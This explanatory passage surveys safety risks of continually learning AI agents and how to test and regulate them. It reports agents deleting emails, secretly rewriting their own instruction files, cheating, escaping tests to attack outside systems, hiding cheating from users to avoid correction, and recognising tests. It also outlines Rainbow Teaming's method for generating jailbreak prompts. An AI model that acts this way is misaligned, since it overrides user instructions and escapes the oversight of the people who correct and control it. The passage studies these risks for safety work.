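as the agent gains experience. V is the average discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, on a scale from 0 to 1. V* is the most that any policy could expect from the same position. This is a modest demand, because it ignores what the agent has already lost. An agent stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it, since no policy could do better from there.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that for such an agent, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some point the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either something eventually destroys the agent, or it ends up so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. A red button illustrates the proof:

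1. An agent has pressed the button ten times without benefit and never presses it again.
2. Everything it has observed also fits another world, in which the eleventh press brings the highest possible reward forever.
3. In that other world, the agent would stay well below the best policy. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too, so it must press the button again.
4. The same argument applies after 11 presses, or 11,000, so the agent never stops for good.
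5. If every press has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n presses is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero.

With ε at 1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

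The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also assumes that the agent can't rule out any computable world in advance. The same proof applies to events other than the agent's own destruction, such as a fire in its owner's kitchen.

None of the curious agents in the Atari experiments was guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible everywhere, and the theorem doesn't show how soon the harm would come. An agent whose bonus fades may stop seeking out the button. The theorem matters more as a limit on what designers can promise, because in a world with permanent dangers they can't offer that guarantee and also expect the agent to stay safe.

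### Stopping early, or asking a mentor

An agent can give up the guarantee and stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable world and weighs each by its probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59, because there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then bring an expected average reward of at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent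 never tries again and will miss the reward if it starts at step 200.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, it defers to the mentor less and less often. In the long run, it provably does at least as well as the mentor, and it may do better.

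Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers, and traps that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps.

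Mentee is safe only while it is exploring. When it acts on its own judgement, it can still misjudge a danger and walk into it. The method also depends on a mentor who avoids disasters, and there may not be one for a task that nobody has done before.

Other kinds of safe exploration have similar drawbacks. An agent can practise in a simulation, but the simulation may leave out the real danger. An agent can also restrict itself to actions it can probably reverse. That rule would stop a kitchen robot from smashing plates, but it would also stop it from cracking eggs.

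Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, propose a simple test for novelty search, in which the algorithm must discover as many new behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. This is hard because the algorithm has to recognise that a behaviour will crash before it has seen a crash.

### Does novelty make a system unsafe?

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are harder to control partly because their designers work indirectly. A designer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but one who hopes an open-ended search will produce intelligence has to guess which conditions might lead to it. Biological evolution, for example, favoured only survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one of many results.

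Such a search can also produce agents with wants of their own. People evolved hunger because eating kept their ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable for an agent to outgrow the incentives that produced it, since love, justice and creativity also go beyond what evolution selected for. The risk remains that a designer can't tell beforehand what the agent will come to want instead.

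Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest testing how predictable artificial systems are by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing each copy with different random numbers. If the copies produce similar results, designers can predict at least something about where the search will go.

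Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a more formal argument. They define the risk of a future product as the harm an observer would expect from it, given what the observer knows now:

R(product) = E[ harm | what the observer knows now ]

A product of an open-ended system is acceptably safe if its risk is within some limit. A safety judgement fails over time if one product is within the limit but a later one exceeds it. Sheth and colleagues use Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who stops learning will always find some later product harder to predict. They conclude that people may learn little about the risk of later products from judging a current one safe.

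This conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone, because a product can be harder to predict without being more harmful. An open-ended system that composes chess problems could surprise its audience indefinitely without hurting anyone. The argument must also assume that the system could make something dangerous and that nothing reliably prevents it from doing so. Both assumptions are plausible for a system that designs molecules. Sheth and colleagues concede a similar point about alignment, which they say can't be derived from novelty and learnability without some measure of human values.

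The definition does support the narrower claim that an old safety check becomes less and less informative, while repeated checks can stay useful if the evaluators keep up. In the endless mathematics textbook, a student who stopped after chapter 1 would have an error of 9 in predicting chapter 10 and 99 in predicting chapter 100, while one who kept reading would always have an error of 1 on the next chapter.

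A system is easier to keep up with if it works slowly. Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as a trilemma, in which improving any two makes the third worse. They don't prove that this always holds, but it reasonably describes many practical choices. They would allow more novelty in art or games than in medicine.

In one of their examples, an agent running on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, was working through someone's email inbox when its context filled up. The software shortened the context and discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent began deleting emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. The failure was serious, but it came from the lost instruction and had little to do with novelty. An ordinary agent with a long task and limited context could fail the same way.

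### How an agent's goals might change

A system's goals may also change as it learns. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes several ways this could happen to language-model agents, starting with their training material. Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add others that encourage good behaviour. But an agent that learns on the job trains on whatever the job rewards. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Composer learned from Cursor's users to ask needless questions, which is a mild example of the same problem.

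An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Suppose an assistant has learned to be both helpful and honest, and a user asks it to write a flattering but false reference. The assistant has to decide which value comes first, and it may settle on a general rule. The post calls this *value systematization*, in which an agent treats its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. A person with ordinary moral views may likewise become a utilitarian, who cares mainly about total welfare, and then extend their concern to animals. But an extreme version of the same reasoning could justify killing people to end their suffering.

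Until recently, a language model's conclusions about its values disappeared at the end of a conversation. An agent with lasting memory can save those conclusions and act on them later. If many copies share a memory, one copy's conclusion can spread to the rest. Goals that involve influencing the future may be especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on to other copies, which a goal like finishing a spreadsheet does not.

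According to the post, all this is much more dangerous when an agent can change without limit in ways people can't read. Notes in plain language are easier to inspect than weights, but a file that defines an agent's personality is easy to copy elsewhere. One proposed remedy is to keep training the agent on its intended character after release, perhaps every day.

The argument about reflection is the least certain. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its view. It responds that planning often involves questioning smaller goals, and that this habit could extend to larger ones. There is little evidence either way so far.

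Agents can already rewrite their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to the file describing how it should behave. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

### Experiments on self-evolving agents

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiments on these risks in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They define *misevolution* as harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data. They tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

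To study changes to a model's weights, the researchers tested models trained by Absolute Zero, the system that writes its own programming exercises. All the models became less safe, even though the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the Absolute Zero training. Several of the models were base models, which have had little training in refusing harmful requests, so the results may not carry over to a finished commercial assistant.

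Memory could do similar damage without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on a large Qwen model worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. With these notes in its context, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. In another test, seven leading models received invented records of past cases with ratings. One model told a person who had been shot to try deep breathing, because reassurance had been rated highly in those records.

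The table shows these results and those of an experiment in which a program searched for a better workflow for writing code. The last column shows the effect of adding a short reminder, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
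| Records of past cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow for writing code | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, produced three answers and then combined them or chose one. It tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

Some of the decline was sudden. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had concluded that refunds lead to good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

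*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) explains that an agent can carry a mistake from one task to another by storing a flawed tool and repeatedly retrieving it for similar but more sensitive work. Shao and colleagues had earlier tested for this problem by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool from the harmless first task could be unsafe in the second. On average, 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. Agents were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in popular software projects. The best model rejected 7.3% of these projects, but 69% when the researchers told it to check for safety first.

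These figures don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 25 pairs to expose particular security flaws and wrote the records of past cases by hand. The experiments also measure behaviour rather than goals. An agent that reads pages of coding advice may simply pay less attention to whether a request is harmful, which would explain why a one-sentence warning partly restored its caution. The study is good evidence that learning from success can weaken safety training, but it doesn't test whether agents adopt new values by reflecting on them or pass them to other copies of themselves.

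### Can users correct the reward?

The refund agent learned from a poor measure of success, and a natural response is to change the measure. The fitness assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine would do this continuously, adjusting its mix of measurements to improve the user's feedback. They see this as a safeguard because, if an agent started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. People correct one another's goals in much the same way, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such corrections offer "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

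Steven Byrnes replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the agent could exploit every version of such a reward. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could attach the fitness tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward also includes sleep, the agent could drug the user. If it also includes the user's approval, the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving it. Using feedback to choose among a hundred measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

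Silver and Sutton could answer that users will notice the paint shaker and correct the reward. Byrnes agrees that such corrections work today and expects them to keep working for some time, but he thinks they will fail once an agent can foresee and prevent them. An invented example shows how the incentive changes over 50 weeks. Honest coaching earns a reward of 0.8 a week and cheating earns 1, but if the user discovers the cheating after two weeks, the agent has to coach honestly from then on.

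| What the agent does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Coaches honestly | 40 |
| Cheats openly and gets caught | 40.4 |
| Cheats and hides it | 50 |

Correcting an agent removes nearly all the benefit of cheating openly, but the agent can still earn a large reward by hiding its cheating. It will probably learn to coach honestly if it can't plan a deception, but if it can, it has a strong reason to deceive the user. An agent rewarded for its own empowerment would have an even more direct reason to resist correction.

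Byrnes also points out that an agent plans using a learned estimate of what will be rewarding, not the reward itself, and that this estimate can be wrong in new situations. Ordinary training corrects the estimate after the agent has acted, which is too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward.

He is less worried about today's language models, because they learn much of their behaviour from human text. An agent that learned almost entirely from experience would not have that starting point. Systems that begin with human data and then learn by reinforcement, as the strongest ones now do, fall in between. Rewarding only short-term results would also reduce the danger, but it would remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

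Recent failures don't settle the dispute. Feedback from real use led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days and Cursor to correct Composer's reward. But neither model had tried to hide the problem from its developers, and Byrnes's objection is about agents that would. He thinks a safe reward probably exists but says nobody has found one yet. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that agents capable of open-ended learning on their own will bring further severe alignment problems.

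### Using continued learning and open-ended search for safety

Freezing a model also has risks. Silver and Sutton point out that a fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world. If a sensor fails, a frozen controller may keep using its readings, while one that learns could detect the fault and work around it. A learning agent could also detect that its behaviour was upsetting people and change it.

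*Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) extends this argument to safety methods. Fixed tests cover only some situations, and a model can learn to do well on them without becoming safer. The paper argues that developers should use small surprises to prepare for larger and less predictable ones. This works for surprises that people survive and understand, but it offers less protection against the first irreversible accident.

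Open-ended search can produce useful surprises on purpose. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses it to find *adversarial prompts*, requests that get a language model to do something its developers tried to prevent. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, the method stores prompts in a grid. One side of the grid might list kinds of risk, such as criminal planning and hacking, and the other might list styles of attack, such as role play. The search then repeats four steps:

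1. Choose a stored prompt, and choose a cell of the grid for the new one.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell.
3. Give the new prompt to the model under test.
4. Compare the result with that of the prompt already in the cell, and keep whichever attack works better.

An attack that gets a model to help plan a burglary may need only small changes to get help with hacking, so one successful attack can lead to another. The grid also keeps the search from producing many versions of the same attack. Developers need this variety because a model trained to resist one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to others.

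A single run of Rainbow Teaming can find hundreds of attack prompts, though it takes a lot of computation and isn't well suited to finding one particular failure. The search is also limited to a grid of categories that people choose in advance. It can find many unfamiliar attacks within those categories, but it can't add a category for a kind of harm that nobody has listed.

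## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and regulated?

Rainbow Teaming tests one version of a model, but a model that keeps learning changes with every update. A full evaluation is too slow and expensive to repeat each time. Researchers have proposed studying how a system changes over long use, limiting how far it can drift from the version that passed testing, and keeping records so that people can find and undo harmful changes. The EU's AI Act allows some learning after release if the company planned for it, much as US regulators allow planned updates to medical devices. This approach suits a product with one purpose better than a general-purpose model.

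### Why test results expire

CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant that learns from programmers' reactions, passes its tests before release. It refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how these results could go out of date within six months, even if no one attacks CodeBot.

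CodeBot might gradually learn how to exploit security flaws from conversations with security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons.

CodeBot could also start refusing less often. Suppose 1,000 programmers object to a refusal, and 990 of them have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. If CodeBot gives in, it pleases all 1,000, including the ten who want to attack someone. Training on user satisfaction therefore teaches it to give in. CodeBot's safety training is in the same weights as its coding skills, so nothing protects the safety training from these updates.

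Finally, CodeBot could learn to recognise tests. Evaluators tend to ask formal, systematic questions, and CodeBot might become more careful with these than with ordinary requests. Testing more often could make this worse, because a model that learns from every conversation also learns from the tests.

CodeBot is invented, but weakening refusals are a real problem, as Shao and colleagues found with their coding agent.

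### When to test again

Cursor's live training can produce a new version of Composer about every five hours, or roughly 1,750 a year. If a full safety evaluation cost $50,000 and took two weeks, evaluating every version would cost about $88 million a year, and Cursor could release another 67 versions before each result arrived.

A cheaper approach is to run a quick check on every version and a full evaluation only when the check raises an alarm:

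total cost = (versions × cost of a quick check) + (alarms × cost of a full evaluation)

If a quick check costs $100 and there are 20 alarms a year, the total is $175,000 + $1,000,000, or about $1.2 million.

The alarm should compare each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, because small declines can add up over many updates. Suppose it goes off when refusals of harmful requests fall by at least one percentage point, and every update lowers them by 0.1 points. If it compares each version only with the one before, it will never go off, even after 100 updates have lowered refusals by 10 points. Using the last fully evaluated version as the baseline would set it off after ten updates. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, takes this second approach by scoring each update against the version that the updates started from and counting the cases that have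 got worse.

The quick check also has to include enough requests. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests will refuse 98% or fewer in a random sample of 200 about 14% of the time. That would cause around 250 false alarms a year and over $12 million of unnecessary evaluations. A sample of 2,000 requests would almost eliminate these false alarms.

Even quick checks become impractical if a system learns separately from each user. With a million users, checking each person's version once at $100 per check would cost $100 million.

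### Evaluating trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose evaluating a system's *trajectory*, the way its behaviour changes as it gains experience. Their method would work roughly as follows:

1. Put copies of the system in a sandbox with simulated users, and let them learn over many sessions. Some users behave normally and others try to corrupt the system.
2. Pause learning at regular intervals and measure what each copy can do and how it tends to behave.
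3. Estimate which kinds of behaviour the system can develop, and how likely each one is.
4. Use the records to train a *predictive monitor*, a program that forecasts a system's later behaviour from its current state and the experiences it is about to have.
5. After release, use the monitor to warn of harmful changes before they happen.

Pausing prevents the copies from learning from the test questions.

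Suppose evaluators give 1,000 copies of CodeBot six months of simulated work, and 30 of them end up writing malware on request. The estimated risk is then 3% for users like the simulated ones. The monitor might learn to detect early signs that those 30 copies shared, and warn the company when a real copy shows them. Its forecasts should also be *calibrated*, so that changes it gives a 20% chance happen about one time in five.

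The estimate depends on how realistic the simulated users are, and Cursor found programmers much harder to simulate than their computers. A system might also behave differently if it detects that it is in a sandbox. Pacchiardi and colleagues say evaluators should account for this.

### Small differences and several end states

Two problems from the study of dynamical systems could make this method fail. The first is *chaotic sensitivity*, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose two copies of an assistant differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour, and the difference doubles every 100 sessions. After 1,000 sessions, the difference is about 1. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about 330 sessions.

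The other problem is that a system may have several *attractors*, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends not to leave. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds, for example, might have stayed cautious if its first unreasonable refund had not earned a high rating. If 1% of possible histories lead to an unsafe attractor, there is a 37% chance that 100 simulated copies will all miss it. If the simulated users never create the conditions that lead to it, even a million copies will miss it.

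A system can have either problem without the other, and an attacker can make both worse. One example is enough to show that a system has one of these problems, but showing that it has neither is much harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with today's systems, which learn in context and from stored notes, and find out how common the problems are.

Developers could then design systems that are easier to predict. For example, they could use learning rules that make small differences shrink instead of grow, or choose intrinsic rewards, such as curiosity, partly for how predictable the resulting behaviour is. Making differences shrink would probably limit how much an assistant can adapt to its user, because it would always return to the same behaviour.

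Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections, including that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They reply that this may be true, but that nobody can know without the evidence their method would provide. Even if it is true, short-term forecasts could still be useful, as they are for the weather.

Another objection is that companies already filter harmful outputs. The reply is that filters can stop clearly harmful answers but may miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late. Critics might also say that evaluators already explore what a model could become, by retraining it and trying to provoke bad behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that these tests have a similar aim, but say they leave out what a particular system will experience in use. They would keep the filters and add something like the monitoring of medicines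 after approval, where regulators collect reports of side effects.

### Limiting, recording and undoing changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a released model can drift from its tested version, and requiring a new evaluation if it drifts further. Drift can be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which predicted forgetting well in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. But a dangerous change in how a model handles rare requests may barely affect the average divergence. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and a model that used to help 1% of the time now helps 99% of the time. The divergence is about 6.5 bits for that request, but only 0.00065 bits on average if nothing else has changed. A drift limit would therefore need separate measurements of the most dangerous behaviours. Cursor already applies a simple limit of this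 kind when it checks each new version of Composer.

A limit can also be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper on robots and other embodied agents, points out that a check that rejects every update will have a perfect safety record, but the agent will learn nothing. If 90 of 100 updates would help and 10 would do harm, rejecting them all prevents the harm but also loses the 90 useful updates. The paper argues that evaluators should count the useful updates a check allows as well as the harmful ones it stops.

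Researchers have already tried logging updates, and one such log, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, showed that its agents had cheated. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a research system that learns while in use and keeps an audit trail for each decision. In a commercial product, a record of what the model learned could include private conversations, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring each user's version could threaten privacy.

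Logs and saved checkpoints also make it easier to reverse a change. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, it knew which version to restore because the model had changed in a single large update. If a fault appears somewhere in 500 small updates, developers can find the update that introduced it by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains that update, and so on. This takes about nine tests, provided the fault persists once it has appeared. Restoring an earlier version discards anything useful the model has learned since then, and it can't undo harm to users.

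Another proposal is to separate a stable part of the system, which handles safety, from a part that learns. A frozen model with stored notes is a simple version of this, and companies already sell these. But separation doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, since notes alone weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' agent.

Evaluators might eventually look inside the model instead. If they knew which 50 internal features made the model refuse requests, they could check them after each batch of updates and might notice damage before the behaviour changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected. This is still a research problem because current methods for finding such features rely on the model staying the same.

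### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety in certain products. Before selling one, a company must complete a *conformity assessment*, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. A coding assistant like CodeBot would usually fall outside these rules.

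Two provisions deal directly with high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool underrates graduates of one college, so the company hires few of them. If the tool is then retrained on data about successful employees, the data will include few graduates of that college, and the tool may rate them even lower.

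The other provision concerns changes that a company plans in advance. A *substantial modification* normally requires a new conformity assessment. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, changes through continued learning don't count as substantial modifications if the company specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

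The company itself carries out this assessment for most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring, so it can both write and approve the plan for what the system may learn. Regulators can still check afterwards.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, shows how hard it can be to identify a substantial modification. Suppose a retailer has a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to evaluate current employees for promotion and to analyse video recordings, that is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the tool every year on the last twelve months of applications is one too. Retraining might slightly change how well the tool works for different groups.

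CERRE argues that routine updates should not normally require a new assessment, because requiring one could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to its project, and both would benefit from such a rule. But CERRE also suggests reviewing periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. This would address the gradual drift that an alarm misses if it compares each version only with the one before.

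### When the high-risk rules start

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The postponed rules include Article 15 but not Article 43, which will still have little effect until there are high-risk requirements to assess systems against. The amendment's explanatory text mentions changes to Article 43's rules for regulated products, but none to its rule on continued learning.

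Systems already on sale before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is also unclear how this rule applies to systems that keep learning. If a company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and the tool retrains itself every week, its weights will soon be different, but it may remain exempt because its design arguably hasn't changed.

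### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. The scope of these rules came into dispute in 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions".

The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, in order to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. This definition fits poorly when an agent escapes by accident and attacks a real company's computers, even though the agent is clearly operating outside the laboratory.

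Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the European Commission interprets the Act broadly, saying that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about models that escaped a test in May. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, counters that the Act is product legislation, designed around putting products on the market, and that there is no consensus on how its powers apply to unreleased models.

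In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over lab incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered such incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

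The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales and restrict or recall a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a recall by switching to another model. He thinks regulators should focus on preventing further incidents, perhaps by restricting models' internet access until the company fixes the problem. OpenAI now restricts its own training in this way.

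It is similarly unclear whether a company that tests a new version of a product on some of its users is doing research or releasing a modified product. For high-risk systems, the rules allow such tests with a written plan, official oversight and users' informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. Live training like Cursor's is even harder to classify, because the company collects the training data by releasing each version.

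### Who is responsible for what a model learns?

Wilf-Townsend gives an example in which a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and may have had no way to detect it. The developer understands the technology better but no longer controls what the model learns.

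Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider, including a new conformity assessment. This rule makes sense for a software company that deliberately retrains a model, but it would be strange to apply it to an insurance agent whose system changed only because they used it.

A developer might also argue that it never wanted the change. Gori points out that EU product liability law lets manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, he says, regulators may have to examine what the company did to prevent the harm.

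### The US model for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a system for approving changes to medical devices in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again.

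In guidance that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results an update must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on newer images and images from other scanners, as long as it still finds at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a separate test set.

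| Proposed change | Covered by the plan? | Collapsed lungs found | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on newer X-rays | Yes | 94% | Release the update |
| Retrain on X-rays from another scanner | Yes | 89% | Keep the old version |
| Look for pneumonia as well | No | – | Apply to the FDA |

A real plan would have more tests, such as one for false alarms. The manufacturer still has to test every update, but it doesn't have to wait for the FDA each time. The plan works because the device has a clear purpose and people can check its answers against a reliable diagnosis.

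A planned update to one system can still cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risks of surgery, and another uses those estimates to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. An update allowed under the first program's plan makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But nobody has changed the alarm program, which was set up for the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

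### Could a plan cover a general-purpose model?

A company could list some changes to a general-purpose model in advance, such as monthly retraining on recent news, but listing the effects would be much harder. People use the same model to write code, translate letters and ask about their health, and training on one task can change how it performs on another. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that sets out an intended purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a modification.

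A plan could instead set limits on results, whatever the model learns. It might require the model to keep refusing 99% of harmful requests and to give no more help with biological weapons than the tested version did. This would make a drift limit legally binding. But the limits would cover only dangers that somebody had thought to measure, and a general-purpose model would need many more tests than an X-ray program. If each test wrongly fails a harmless update 1% of the time, and the results are independent, the update will pass three tests 97% of the time but 300 tests only 5% of the time. More accurate tests would reduce this problem but cost more.

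It might also be hard to decide which models need a plan. Wilf-Townsend notes that the AI Act and a recent California law, SB 53, apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A model below that threshold could later gain dangerous abilities through use.

Plans may be more practical for narrow products built on general-purpose models, such as the retailer's hiring tool. The tool has a defined purpose, and its maker can test it on suitable applications. But the tool's accuracy may change considerably when the supplier replaces the underlying model. Whether that requires a new assessment depends on whether the tool's maker planned for it, and the maker may know very little about the next model in advance.
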